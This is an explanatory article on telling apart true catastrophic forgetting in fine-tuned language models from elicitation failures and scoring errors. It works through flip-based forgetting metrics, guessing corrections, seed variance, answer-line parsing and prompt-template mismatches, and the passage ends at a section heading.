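# Forgotten or Not Elicited: Testing Whether Better Prompting Restores a Language Model's Lost Performance

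## What it means for a model to have forgotten a task

Apparent forgetting is a drop in a language model's measured performance on a task it used to do, when the cause is not yet known. It typically follows further training or compression. The model may have lost the knowledge, or it may still have the knowledge but no longer use it when the question is worded as it is in the test. It may also be answering correctly in a format that the scoring program rejects. These problems need different fixes, and a test score alone is not enough to tell them apart.

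### Weights, training and prompts

A language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or fragment of a word) that might come next. It produces an answer by adding one token after another. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers (usually billions of them) that training adjusts. Developers first pretrain a model on a large body of general text. Many then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a narrower set of data, such as medical exam questions. A variant called LoRA uses fewer computing resources because it freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices instead. Developers may also compress a finished model by storing each weight less precisely or deleting some weights, so that it needs less memory or computation to run.

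Continual learning means learning one task after another. People are good at it, but *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), an overview of the field, describes deep neural networks as almost completely unable to do it.

A prompt is the text that a user or tester gives the model. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction and a question. A few-shot prompt adds several solved examples, called demonstrations. In-context learning is when a model uses these demonstrations to do the task, with no change to its weights. Some models write out their reasoning, called the rationale, before the answer. Models trained for conversation are also designed to take input in a chat template, the fixed markup that separates system, user and assistant text. Without the template, the model gets a kind of input that was rare in its conversational training.

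In an invented example, a developer trains a model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, with entailment, neutral and contradiction as the permitted answers. Given "The doctor told Maria to walk for an hour every evening" and "Maria received advice from a doctor", the model correctly replies "entailment". The developer then fine-tunes it to sort forum questions by topic. Given the same instruction and sentences again, the model replies "Health and Wellness".

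The sentences are invented, but *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports a real case of the error. After training on topics from Yahoo's question-and-answer site, a model gave this same reply to an entailment question.

### Catastrophic forgetting and the inference it invites

Researchers observed this problem in small neural networks long before large language models existed. In 1989 McCloskey and Cohen trained a network on the seventeen single-digit addition problems that include a 1 until it got all of them right, then trained it on the seventeen that include a 2. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, recounts that accuracy on the old problems fell from 100% to 20% within one to five learning trials on the new ones, to 1% after five more, and to zero by fifteen trials.

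French attributes this to such a network keeping everything in a single set of shared weights. Picture the weights as a point in a space with one dimension per weight. Learning the new sums moves the point to a place that suits them, and if that place is bad for the old sums, the network loses the old answers. Even a small move can do this, because the space has what French calls "weight cliffs", where a short step ruins earlier learning. The shared weights can't simply be removed, because they also allow the network to generalize.

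Researchers still commonly infer that a model's old knowledge is gone when training changes its weights and its score on an old task falls. *Self-Distillation as a Performance Recovery Mechanism for LLMs* (2026) describes catastrophic forgetting in language models as fine-tuning that "overwrites knowledge acquired in prior trainings". *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) makes a stronger claim about a small Llama model that other researchers had trained to compress its mathematical reasoning. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the model scored 25.44%, down from 46.07% before that training and close to the 25% expected from random guessing. The paper concludes that the model's general knowledge "is gone, not merely degraded".

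That conclusion is too strong to draw from one score. The same model scored 32.34% and 50.80% on two other multiple-choice tests where guessing would also give 25%, so it had kept some ability. A model could also score at chance on MMLU merely because it had stopped connecting the options with the expected form of answer.

The first studies of forgetting in neural networks counted an item as forgotten if the network's outputs strayed too far from the learned answer. Hetherington and Seidenberg instead measured how long the network took to relearn the old items, a method called savings that goes back to Ebbinghaus's work on human memory. French recounts that networks that seemed to have lost everything could often relearn it very quickly, so poor outputs did not prove that the learning was gone. At a workshop that French describes in *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks* (1993),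 all the speakers measured forgetting by savings. Later work found that some catastrophic forgetting was deeper, and the same may be true of forgetting in language models.

### Three explanations of a lower score

Erasure means that the knowledge or skill is no longer in the weights. The model that answered "Health and Wellness" would have to learn again how to compare two sentences. There is good reason to take this possibility seriously, since a finite set of weights can hold only so much. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports a lower bound on forgetting that comes from limited capacity, even though replaying old data during training reduces the forgetting a great deal. (The paper defines forgetting as a change in the model's outputs on earlier data, a definition that leaves the cause of any particular change open.)

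Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it has, through prompting or light training. In an elicitation failure, the ability is still in the weights, but the prompt does not bring it out. If this is what happened, the model could still work out that Maria received advice, but the instruction that used to trigger that comparison triggers topic sorting after the fine-tuning.

The remaining possibility is a scoring error. Suppose the model's full reply was "Health and Wellness", then a line break, then "The first sentence entails the second". A scorer that reads only the first line would mark this wrong. A scorer that accepts only the word "entailment" would also reject "Yes, it follows". For facts, *Knowing but Not Saying* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between a model that has lost the fact, one that fails to reach it when answering freely, and one that expresses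 it in a form the metric cannot match.

A single drop in performance can include all of these cases on different test items, so for a whole benchmark the useful answer is usually the proportion of items in each case.

The reply "Health and Wellness" is weak evidence by itself that the model still retains the original task. A wrong label from the permitted list would look like a mistake about Maria, whereas a topic label looks like the model doing some other job correctly. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) documents the same kind of intrusion. The experimenters trained a model on twenty facts in succession and examined 327 wrong answers about facts that it could no longer give. Of these, 225 (68.8%) contained content from a fact learned later. The paper suggests a selective loss of access rather than general damage. The intrusions are evidence against general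 damage, but much weaker evidence against erasure, because a model in which the new fact had overwritten the old one would presumably make the same mistake.

Seeing the drop many times makes it more certain but doesn't reveal its cause either. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of fine-tuning for reasoning in Greek, commonsense scores fell by 3 percentage points in all twelve fine-tuned versions. The drop turned out to come from the way the test elicited the answers, although it looked like typical catastrophic forgetting.

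### Competence and performance

Linguists have had terms for this problem since the 1960s. Chomsky (1965), in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, defines competence as "the speaker-hearer's knowledge of his language" and performance as the actual use of language in concrete situations. Performance would directly reflect competence only in an ideal speaker, free of distraction, slips and limits on memory. Real speech is full of false starts and changes of plan, and the linguist has to infer from it the system of rules the speaker has mastered.

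Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, uses developmental psychology to bring the distinction to machine learning. Babies drop their favorite toys without seeming to expect them to fall, which looks like ignorance of gravity. But they stare measurably longer at objects floating in mid-air than at objects resting on a surface, so they do have the knowledge, and poor control of their hands may have kept it from showing. Chimpanzees, by contrast, seem to lack the competence for language. Those raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, but perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught a chimpanzee called Nim sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax, and Firestone thinks this makes it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence.

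In both cases the researchers removed a suspected obstacle and tested again. A recovery test does the same with a language model. The experimenter changes the prompt or another input and checks whether the lost performance returns. A success is more informative than a failure. The babies' stares are evidence of knowledge, while Nim's failure makes a missing ability more likely but doesn't rule out another obstacle.

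Firestone notes that the theoretical status of the distinction is under debate, and it is also hard to test in language models. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026), a framework for measuring what further training does to a model, separates what a model can do from what it does by default and from how reliably it carries out instructions. It cites both Chomsky and Firestone for the idea. It defines the first category as what the model can do "if prompted ideally", but nobody can try every prompt, so experiments can only set a lower bound on competence in this sense.

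A model can know a fact and still fail to produce it in many attempts with one prompt. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports cases where a model knew a fact fully, by the study's measure of hidden knowledge, but none of a thousand sampled answers was correct. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) separates encoding failure, where the fact is not in the model, from recall failure, where it is stored but inaccessible. The paper also allows for facts that the model can recall only when it reasons first, and acknowledges that its tests may miss some stored facts. Neither paper's account depends on the model having lost anything, since a fact can be hard to recall from the start. This is one reason to test the old model alongside the new one.

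### The names for elicitation failure

Since 2023, researchers have introduced at least five names for elicitation failure or something close to it. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan came first, with a hypothesis that Sun and colleagues call "task inference". As Sun and colleagues describe it, a model first infers which task it faces and then applies the matching ability, and fine-tuning biases that inference toward the tasks in the new data. On this account, the model would be mistaking the sentences about Maria for a forum question.

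Also in 2023, *Do Compressed LLMs Forget Knowledge?*, by Hoang, Cho and colleagues, distinguished "knowledge displaced" from "knowledge forgotten" in compressed models. Displaced knowledge has shifted inside the model, so the established route to it no longer works, but a suitable addition to the input can redirect the model to it.

Sun and colleagues introduced "pseudo forgetting" in November 2024 for a drop that occurs because the original instruction no longer activates an intact ability. The model then writes a wrong rationale and follows it to a wrong answer. They brought back most of the lost answers by adding meaningless text to the instruction. In January 2025 came "spurious forgetting", from Zheng, Cai and colleagues, in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They attribute the drop to a loss of task alignment, the ability to apply knowledge to the task,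 and summarize the idea in a formula:

Task performance = task alignment + underlying knowledge

A model needs both alignment and knowledge, so the plus sign is best not taken literally. A perfectly aligned model with no knowledge would be unlikely to score half marks. In August 2026, Chen and colleagues named "factual access failure", in which a fine-tuned model can still select or rank the correct answer among candidates but does not produce it when answering freely.

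These names describe different failures. Pseudo forgetting means that the link between the instruction and the ability is at fault, so changing the prompt should be enough to fix it. Spurious forgetting implies more damage than the word "spurious" suggests, because later training has undone an alignment that earlier training put into the weights. Zheng and colleagues restored that alignment by training again on other examples of the old task, and a model might well respond to such training even if no change of wording helps. Factual access failure is broader in a different way, because Chen and colleagues include answers that fail through verbosity or formatting, and some of those failures are scoring errors.

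They also differ on how much survives. Sun and colleagues conclude that their models did not forget the earlier abilities, while Chen and colleagues find both genuine wrong answers and failures of expression. In newer work, the answer depends on when the model is tested. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, describe a reversible loss of access that affects many facts at once, followed by a slow erosion of individual facts. They reserve the word "catastrophic" for the erosion. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar sequence in models trained on an artificial grammar. Fine-tuning quickly suppressed the use of certain rules, but the models' internal representations of those rules deteriorated only after much longer training. Two laboratories could therefore fine-tune the same model for different lengths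 of time and reasonably disagree about whether it had forgotten.

### Why the diagnosis matters

If the knowledge is gone, restoring it requires finding suitable data and training the model again. Hoang and colleagues pair each of their two hypotheses with a repair. Forgotten knowledge has to be relearned with additional parameters, while displaced knowledge needs only a change to the input. A scoring error requires a better scorer and no change to the model.

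Misdiagnosing the failure can lead to the wrong fix. A developer who retrains a model because of a faulty scorer pays for unnecessary training and risks making the model forget other tasks. If the skill is gone, rewriting the prompt may only make the output look better. For example, telling the model to choose among entailment, neutral and contradiction may well stop it from answering "Health and Wellness", but if it then answers "neutral" about Maria, it is still wrong.

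Even a confirmed elicitation failure may matter a lot to the people using the model. A new prompt helps whoever can change the prompt, but customers who keep typing the old one still get topic labels. For them the task has stopped working, even if the model can still do it. Thede and colleagues therefore count any systematic drift that harms a model's capabilities, default behavior or reliability as forgetting. In one of their examples, after further training on legal data, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model's scores for factual knowledge and instruction following rose by 0.4% and 0.7%, but its robustness across languages fell by 16.4%.

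## Measuring the drop item by item

Before explaining a drop, a tester needs to know which answers changed. Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right before fine-tuning and 700 after. It may have lost 100 correct answers and gained none, or it may have lost 250 and gained 150, in which case the training changed far more than the ten-point drop suggests. To tell these cases apart, the tester has to ask both models the same questions in the same way and keep every answer.

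Even then, some of the lost answers may have been lucky guesses, and part of the drop may come from random variation in one training run. A tester who ignores this can look for the cause of a loss of ability that didn't occur.

### Flips in both directions

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, sort test items by whether the model answered them correctly before and after further training. They count a flip from right to wrong (1→0) as forgetting and a flip from wrong to right (0→1) as backward transfer, meaning that new training has improved performance on old material. For N items:

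F = (number of 1→0 flips) / N

BT = (number of 0→1 flips) / N

F minus BT is the fall in accuracy. In the example above, F is 10% and BT is zero in the first case, and F is 25% and BT is 15% in the second.

They measure forgetting and backward transfer separately because one piece of knowledge can't replace another. Remembering one US president doesn't make up for forgetting a different one. When they compared the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with its instruction-tuned version (trained to follow users' requests), they found 8.0% forgetting and 8.9% backward transfer after correcting for guessing. The average alone would have shown a change of about one point.

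Every flip, in either direction, also adds noise to the measured drop. With 1,000 questions, the 95% margin of error on the ten-point drop is about 1.9 points in the first case and 3.9 in the second.

### Lucky guesses

Many tests of knowledge are multiple-choice, so guessing alone produces flips. If two models answer yes-or-no questions at random, F will be about 25%, because the first gets half of them right and the second gets half of those wrong.

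Harmon and colleagues estimate the effect of guessing from accuracy alone. They suppose that a model either knows the answer or picks one of the k options at random. A random pick is wrong k − 1 times out of k, so for every k − 1 wrong answers there should be one lucky right answer. If the model's accuracy is a, its share of lucky answers is therefore:

(1 − a) / (k − 1)

A 1→0 flip that comes purely from chance needs a lucky answer before training and a wrong answer after it. If accuracy is A before and B after, and the two events are independent, the expected share of such flips is:

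chance term = (1 − A) / (k − 1) × (1 − B)

Corrected forgetting is F minus this term, or zero if the result would be negative. For BT, the wrong answer comes first and the lucky guess second, but the product is the same, so the correction subtracts the same amount from F and BT.

If accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70%, the share of lucky answers before training is 20% / 3, or about 6.7%. Multiplying this by the 30% of answers that are wrong afterward gives a chance term of 2%, so if F is 10%, the corrected value is 8%. Harmon and colleagues used this example in their 2025 preprint but gave the result as "only about 6%". The 2026 published version repeats that figure, although the formula in both versions gives 8%.

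The correction is too small in a common situation. Multiplying by 1 − B implies that a question the model guessed correctly before training is no more likely than any other to be answered wrong afterward. But a model that had to guess once will usually have to guess again. If a model knows 73.3% of the answers and guesses the rest, it might score 80%. Suppose further training doesn't change what it knows, but it guesses afresh on the other questions. It will then miss three-quarters of the 6.7% it had guessed correctly, so F will be 5%. The chance term is only 1.3%, which leaves 3.7% as apparent forgetting.

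Guessing can also hide a loss, since a model that no longer knows an answer will still get it right one time in four. On the same assumptions, a model that scores 80% knows 73.3% of the answers and one that scores 70% knows 60%, so a ten-point drop in accuracy would mean a 13.3-point drop in what the model knows. Harmon and colleagues report each forgetting score alongside the share of answers the model knew before training, which is the most it could forget.

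They also checked their correction against a stricter count. They ran each test at least three times with different random seeds (the numbers that start a program's random choices) and counted only items on which pairs of runs agreed, both before and after training. A model that is guessing rarely gets the same question right twice, so this count excludes most lucky guesses. The two measures were highly correlated across tests, and the overall trends stayed the same. This is good evidence for the comparisons between models, but weaker evidence for the exact percentages.

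### What the flips look like in released models

Harmon and colleagues applied the method to almost 30 pairs of models, each consisting of a starting model and a version of it with further training. The main text lists 12 public benchmarks, divided into nearly 100 smaller tests, but an appendix lists 18. They call forgetting low below 10%, moderate between 10% and 20%, and high above 20%. The table gives the corrected totals for a few of the pairs.

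| Further training | Resulting model | Forgetting | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| More pretraining, on code | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 7.6% | 6.2% |
| More pretraining, on mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 12.9% | 6.3% |
| Instruction tuning | Llama 3.1 Instruct 8B | 10.8% | 11.4% |
| Reasoning training of a base model | R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 9.3% | 15.4% |
| Reasoning training, little data | s1.1 32B | 3.9% | 6.2% |
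| Reasoning training, much data | OpenMath2 8B | 28.8% | 4.2% |

Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, far less than earlier work on continual learning had suggested. Larger models usually forgot less. In the Qwen2.5 family, forgetting after instruction tuning was 8.5% for the 3-billion-parameter model and 6.7% for the 32-billion-parameter model. Training a base model to reason brought the largest gains, especially in mathematics with open answers, where R1-Distill-Llama gained 49.2% of the items. Training on small amounts of reasoning data produced little forgetting and few gains.

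With large amounts of reasoning data, forgetting ranged from 1.3% in one model to the 28.8% in the table. Harmon and colleagues found no single factor that explained the spread. Models trained on a narrow subject tended to forget more than those trained on a mixture. Averaging the weights of the old and new models, a remedy some researchers recommend, did not reliably help.

Losses were often worst in the categories the paper labels Culture and Knowledge. Llama 3.1 lost 25.3% in Culture after instruction tuning. That category consists of two tests, one on sports and one on film recommendations, so it is not a broad measure of a model's grasp of the world's cultures.

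Harmon and colleagues warn that their corrected score may reflect a failure to elicit knowledge the model still has, and they think backward transfer often comes from better elicitation. This caveat matters more than its brief mention in the paper suggests, because some of their highest forgetting scores belong to models that often ignored instructions about how to answer, and the forgetting they measured in specialized models changed considerably with the style of prompt. Agreement between seeds helps to rule out luck, but it can't rule out that a model fails every time because it misreads the instruction.

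### Training the same model three times

All these figures describe particular released models. Repeating the test shows how much a model's answers vary, but not how different the model would be if its developer trained it again.

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for Greek reasoning three times with LoRA, changing only the random seed. The seed set the starting values of the matrices that LoRA adds and the order of the training examples. During testing, each model always chose the most probable next token, so the test added no randomness. The three models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4.

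The original model scored 77.2. A researcher who had trained only the third version would have reported a loss of 0.8 points and probably concluded that the model had forgotten nothing. With only the second version, the same researcher would have reported a loss of 8.5 points and might have looked for the cause in the Greek data. Kirouane and Petrocheilos had similarly written down five conclusions about better data and training schedules, which the three runs overturned because every difference was smaller than the gap between seeds.

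The seed problem matters for claims about causes, such as "training on this data makes models forget logic", because those claims depend on what the same training would do if it were run again. Someone deciding whether to release the second model can take its low score at face value, apart from the usual sampling error of a 1,000-question test, which the paper puts at 3.4 points either way.

The standard deviation of the three scores is 4.4 points. If that is right, and if scores follow a normal distribution, two single runs of the same recipe will often differ by six points and occasionally by more than twelve. The number of runs needed to detect a real difference of D points between two recipes, with a 5% false-alarm rate and a 90% chance of success, is roughly:

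runs per recipe = 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × 4.4 / D)²

This comes to about 11 runs of each recipe for a difference of 6.3 points, the largest that Kirouane and Petrocheilos wanted to test, and about 40 for a difference of 3.2 points. They didn't have the resources for either number of runs.

But three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 2.3 to 27.7 points. Detecting the 6.3-point difference would take three runs per recipe at the lower end and about 400 at the upper end. The assumption that scores are normally distributed is also doubtful. Two of the scores are almost identical and the third is far below them, which looks more like an occasional failed run than steady variation. In the low run, the logic score was 35.6, against 56.2 and 54.0 in the others, and the model left out the requested answer line much more often. The experiment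 shows that a single run can mislead badly, but it doesn't give testers a figure, whether 7.7 points or any other, that they can apply to their own models.

One difference in accuracy did remain, a gap of 6.9 points between two kinds of training recipe. It was no larger than the gap between seeds, but Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated it from 15 separately trained models. Repeating the training takes a lot of compute, but even one or two extra runs help a study of forgetting because they show which items flip every time. An item that only one run in three gets wrong is weak evidence about the effect of the training data.

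### Answers that come and go during training

A single training run also allows many comparisons, because developers usually save versions of the model, called checkpoints, at intervals. In *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained three Qwen2.5 models on about 4,000 mathematics problems, once to imitate correct solutions and once with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. They saved and tested eight checkpoints from each run.

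Individual answers kept switching between right and wrong. In one reinforcement-learning run, 32.3% of the questions in OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, went from right to wrong at least once between neighboring checkpoints. Li and colleagues define temporal forgetting as the share of questions that some checkpoint got right and the final one got wrong. It ranged from 6.4% to 56.1%. (Their abstract describes these as percentages of the final errors, but by their own definition they are percentages of all questions.)

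The highest figure, 56.1%, could arise even if the model never knew the answers, since random guessing would produce a higher one. It comes from GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with four options each, on which the final model scored 25.3%, about the level of guessing. Eight models guessing at random would together get 90% of such questions right at least once, and each would get 25% right, so temporal forgetting would be 65%.

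Guessing is a poor explanation for the results on problems with open answers. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the 7-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning solved 73.8% at the end of training, but 89.6% were solved by at least one checkpoint. This comparison is unfair because the eight checkpoints get eight attempts and the final model gets one. For a better test, Li and colleagues drew 64 answers to each problem from the final model alone, then 64 spread over all eight checkpoints, and counted how often at least one was correct. The mixture did better by more than 19, 13 and 4 percentage points on three sets of competition problems. Even with the same number of attempts, then, the checkpoints do seem to differ in which problems they can solve.

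This makes a 1→0 flip look less permanent. If the developer had stopped training one checkpoint earlier, the list of "forgotten" problems would have been different, and some of them would have become solvable again with a little more training. Such quick recoveries suggest that the model does not have to learn the skill from scratch, although the training was on mathematics throughout and may have taught it again.

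Li and colleagues also compared 13 fine-tuned models with their starting points, using F without the correction for guessing. The average was 9.5%. One of the models, OpenR1-Qwen-7B, improved from 42.5% to 56.6% on OlympiadBench but still lost 9.2% of the questions, so it must have gained about 23%. A model can therefore lose many correct answers on a test where its rising score gives no reason to look for forgetting.

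### From flipped items to "lost knowledge"

*Synthesis by Design* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily researchers can turn a count of flips into a claim about what a model knows. The team generated 39,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions and used them to fine-tune several models. Qwen-2-7B improved from 67.55% to 78.01% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, but fell from 46.2% to 39.7% on the harder MATH test.

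We can be fairly confident that the drop is real. MATH has 5,000 test problems, so sampling error is small, and its answers are open-ended, so lucky guesses should be rare. Xu and colleagues report only one score for each training set, but they also fine-tuned the same model on five data sets from other researchers, and its MATH score fell every time. An unlucky seed therefore probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

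They suspected catastrophic forgetting, so they counted the problems that changed between right and wrong after fine-tuning. On 9.1% of the MATH problems, the original model was right and the fine-tuned model was wrong. This is more than the net drop of 6.5 points, which they take as evidence that the loss is "primarily due to knowledge forgetting".

But F can never be smaller than the net drop, because it equals the drop plus BT, and BT can't be negative. Here BT must be about 2.6%, so roughly 455 problems went from right to wrong and 130 from wrong to right. The same inequality would hold if the model had kept all its knowledge and the scoring program had rejected 455 correct answers. The comparison therefore can't support forgetting over any other explanation.

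Xu and colleagues also give an example in which a function satisfies f(x + y) = f(x)f(y) for all real numbers, f(2) is 9, and the model has to find f(5). The original model recognizes the equation as a property of exponential functions, works out that f(x) = 3ˣ, and correctly answers 243. The fine-tuned model tries numbers instead. It finds that f(4) is 81, divides by f(2) to get 9, mistakes the result for f(3), and answers 81.

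This is a real mistake, and the answer would still be wrong under any scoring method. But it shows only that the model didn't mention exponential functions, not that it no longer knows about them. Xu and colleagues seem to recognize this, because they suggest that fine-tuning "suppresses this retrieval ability", which is a different hypothesis from lost knowledge. If it is right, the drop may be at least partly an elicitation failure.

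Xu and colleagues used only one prompt, which told the model to solve the problem step by step and put its answer in a box. They could have retested the fine-tuned model on the 455 problems with a different instruction, or told it that f is exponential and checked whether it could finish the solution. Retesting only the flipped items introduces its own bias, which needs a control. The fine-tuned model's solution ends with "The answer is 81" after a row of hash marks, without the box that the prompt requested, so an easier first check would be to read some of the other 454 solutions and see whether the scorer missed any correct answers.

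## Checking the answer format, the prompt template and the scoring

Before writing new prompts, a tester should check whether the old test still works on the new model. Further training changes how a model writes as well as what it can do, so a scoring program that suited the original model may score the new model's answers incorrectly. Most of the checks are quick. Reading a sample of answers takes an hour or two, rescoring saved answers takes minutes, and only the later checks require running the model again.

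### Reading the raw outputs

The best place to start is a random sample of the items that flipped from right to wrong. Some problems are obvious, such as an answer that stops in mid-sentence because it hit the output limit. Kirouane and Petrocheilos report this problem in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*. With a limit of 1,536 tokens, the original Qwen model never reached a final answer on 670 of 1,000 Greek questions, and it scored 20.8. With 4,096 tokens it scored 77.2. Their fine-tuned Qwen models wrote much shorter reasoning, so the lower limit would have made the training look like an enormous improvement. If training instead makes a model wordier, the same limit will make the model look as if it has forgotten something.

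Other errors are visible only to someone who knows the language. Greek speakers write seventeen thousand five hundred as 17.500 and three and a half as 3,5. The study's scoring program followed the English convention, so it read 114.200 as 114.2 and 3,5 as 35. The fine-tuned Qwen model wrote six of its mathematics answers with a Greek thousands separator, and the program marked five of them wrong although they were right. This penalty for correct Greek formatting lowered the model's score by only 0.45 percentage points.

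Harmon and colleagues asked for a last line such as "Answer: B", with the option letter capitalized and no extra punctuation or trailing spaces. They found that some outputs from models trained to reason about code gave a number instead of a letter when the options were numbers, and others put the answer inside Python code. Two of these models had forgetting scores of 17.7% and 14.9%, among the highest in the study. They acknowledge that such scores depend heavily on how the program extracts the answer.

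A small sample is enough to rule out a high rate of scoring errors. If a tester reads 50 randomly chosen flips and finds no scoring errors, the true error rate among all flips is probably below 6%. (When no errors are found, the 95% upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of items read.) Reading some flips from wrong to right is also worthwhile, because a scorer that marks the original model's correct answers as wrong will create false gains.

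### Counting the missing answers

The next check is to count how often the scoring program failed to find an answer in the expected place. Kirouane and Petrocheilos fine-tuned four models on about 118,000 Greek examples, half of them with written reasoning, and tested them on 5,156 Greek questions. The prompt told the model to finish with a line stating its answer. The final version of the scoring program looked for that line first and searched the rest of the text only if the line was missing. The table gives the percentage of questions for which the response had no answer line, before and after fine-tuning.

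| Model | Mathematics | Commonsense | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 3.3 → 18.2 | 0.5 → 22.9 | 0.2 → 46.3 |
| GPT-OSS, first version | 2.4 → 34.9 | 5.2 → 83.5 | 0.7 → 77.4 |
| GPT-OSS, with format repair | 2.4 → 17.2 | 5.2 → 25.7 | 0.7 → 50.9 |
| NemotronH | 8.3 → 1.7 | 6.2 → 1.8 | 6.6 → 39.9 |
| Nemotron-3.5 | 1.4 → 16.1 | 1.9 → 14.7 | 4.4 → 5.3 |

The first fine-tuned version of GPT-OSS, an OpenAI model, had stopped writing the answer line on most of the Greek commonsense and logic questions. It could still write one, since it left the line out on only about 5% of English questions.

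These counts can also rule out formatting as the explanation for a lower score. NemotronH, an NVIDIA model, left out the line on fewer mathematics questions after fine-tuning than before, yet its score fell from 86.6 to 71.5. Even if all the answers without the line were right, they would account for only 1.7 of the 15.1 points lost.

### Why parsed answers give a biased estimate

A natural next step is to ignore the answers without a line and recalculate accuracy on the rest. For the Qwen model this changes the picture considerably. (The logic score is the average of the success rates on true, false and unknown statements, so a model that always gave the same answer would score 33.)

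| Qwen3.6 | Mathematics | Commonsense | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, all answers | 92.9 | 82.4 | 42.6 |
| Fine-tuned, all answers | 83.3 | 75.8 | 37.3 |
| Original, parsed answers only | 96.0 | 82.8 | 42.7 |
| Fine-tuned, parsed answers only | 95.8 | 78.8 | 39.5 |

The drop in mathematics shrinks from 9.6 points to 0.2, the drop in commonsense to 4.0, and the drop in logic to 3.2. Kirouane and Petrocheilos conclude that format accounts for a substantial part of each drop.

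Accuracy on parsed answers tends to overstate the ability of a model that often fails to finish. Suppose a model answers all 80 easy questions and gets 76 right, but on 20 hard questions it repeats itself until it runs out of tokens. Its accuracy on parsed answers is 95%, although it can't solve any of the hard questions. Those answers are missing because the model failed at the task, so leaving the questions out hides the failure.

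The Greek results show some signs of this. By subtraction, the original Qwen model got almost none of the mathematics questions right when it left out the line, and the fine-tuned model got about 27% right when it did. The repaired version of GPT-OSS gave a parsable answer to far more of the logic questions than the first version did. Its score on all answers was slightly higher, but its score on parsed answers was lower, at 30.0 against 36.5, so the first version may have left out the line mainly on harder questions. In mathematics, however, the parsed score rose, and the two versions also differ in their training.

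A report can give accuracy as a range instead of a single number. The fine-tuned Qwen model stated a correct answer in the right place on 78.4% of the mathematics questions. Its accuracy is therefore 78.4% if all its other answers were wrong and 96.6% if they were all right. The original model's 92.9% falls within this range, so these figures alone don't show whether the model got worse at mathematics.

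The tester can learn more with two easy checks. One is to look up how the original model did on the questions where the new model left out the line. If the original model did at least as well on them as on the rest, the selection is probably harmless. The other is to append "The answer is" to the new model's unfinished response and let it complete the line, although this won't help if the reasoning never reached a conclusion.

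### Scoring more leniently

A lenient scorer accepts an answer in any form, for example "Yes, it follows" instead of "entailment". If the drop disappears under lenient scoring, the answer format probably caused it. But lenient scoring can also introduce errors.

The first scorer in the Greek study searched the whole response and took the last option mentioned as the answer. If a model chose B and then explained why C and D were wrong, the scorer recorded D. This penalized only wordy models. On one set of questions, it gave the fine-tuned model a false advantage of 29.8 points, which disappeared when the scorer read the requested answer line first.

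It is therefore best to report both a strict and a lenient score. If both fall by the same amount, the answer format is an unlikely cause. A tester can check the lenient scorer by shuffling the answer key, so that the scorer compares each response with another question's correct option. On four-option questions, the score should then be close to 25%. A much higher score would mean the scorer gives credit for merely mentioning the right letter.

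Lenient scoring can find a correct answer only if the reply contains one. If the model answers the question about Maria with only "Health and Wellness", no scorer can find in that reply a correct judgment about the two sentences, and the tester has to run the model again.

### Matching the prompt template

Before running the test, the tester should check that the input has the form the model saw in training. Kirouane and Petrocheilos got this wrong when they retested their fine-tuned Qwen model for a fresh baseline. The answer line was missing from 1.1% of the new outputs, compared with 24% in their earlier measurement. They rescored the old outputs with the current program and got 24.1%, so the scorer hadn't changed. The cause was the program that generated the answers, which by default filled in the chat template with reasoning switched off. It had run for four hours, saving the wrong kind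 of answers under a misleading filename.

The format failure nearly disappeared when the model didn't reason first, even though the weights were the same in both tests. A tester who had used one setting for the original model and the other for the new one could have wrongly attributed the difference to training.

Harmon and colleagues made a larger comparison using the versions of Qwen2.5 with further pretraining on code or mathematics. These are base models, which have not been trained to hold a conversation. The specialized models seemed to have forgotten a great deal when tested with a zero-shot prompt in a chat template. For instance, a coding model asked who the US president was might answer and then continue with code, which made the answer hard to extract. Forgetting was much lower with a few-shot prompt, whose solved examples showed the expected format, at 6.4% to 8.0% for the four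 coding models and 12.9% for the mathematics model.

Most of the apparent loss under the chat prompt was therefore not a loss of knowledge. But the general model had performed better with that prompt, so the specialized training did have a real effect, which Harmon and colleagues describe as weaker instruction following and knowledge that is harder to elicit. Anyone who uses a coding model through a chat interface will notice this effect.

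Solved examples are also unsuitable for some tests. A test of truthfulness or safety is supposed to measure the model's default behavior, and solved examples would show the model how to behave. Harmon and colleagues suggest trying examples that show the question-and-answer format without any real content.

Giving each model the prompt that suits it can create a different problem, because the models then differ in prompt as well as training. Harmon and colleagues generally gave base models a few-shot prompt and models with later training a zero-shot one. On MMLU, the base models also answered without writing out their reasoning, while the others reasoned first. After instruction tuning, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model gained 19.0% of the items in a mathematics category made up largely of MMLU subjects. Some of that gain may come from the reasoning rather than the training. Running both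 models with both prompts takes twice as long, but it separates the effects of prompt and training.

### Constraining the form of the answer

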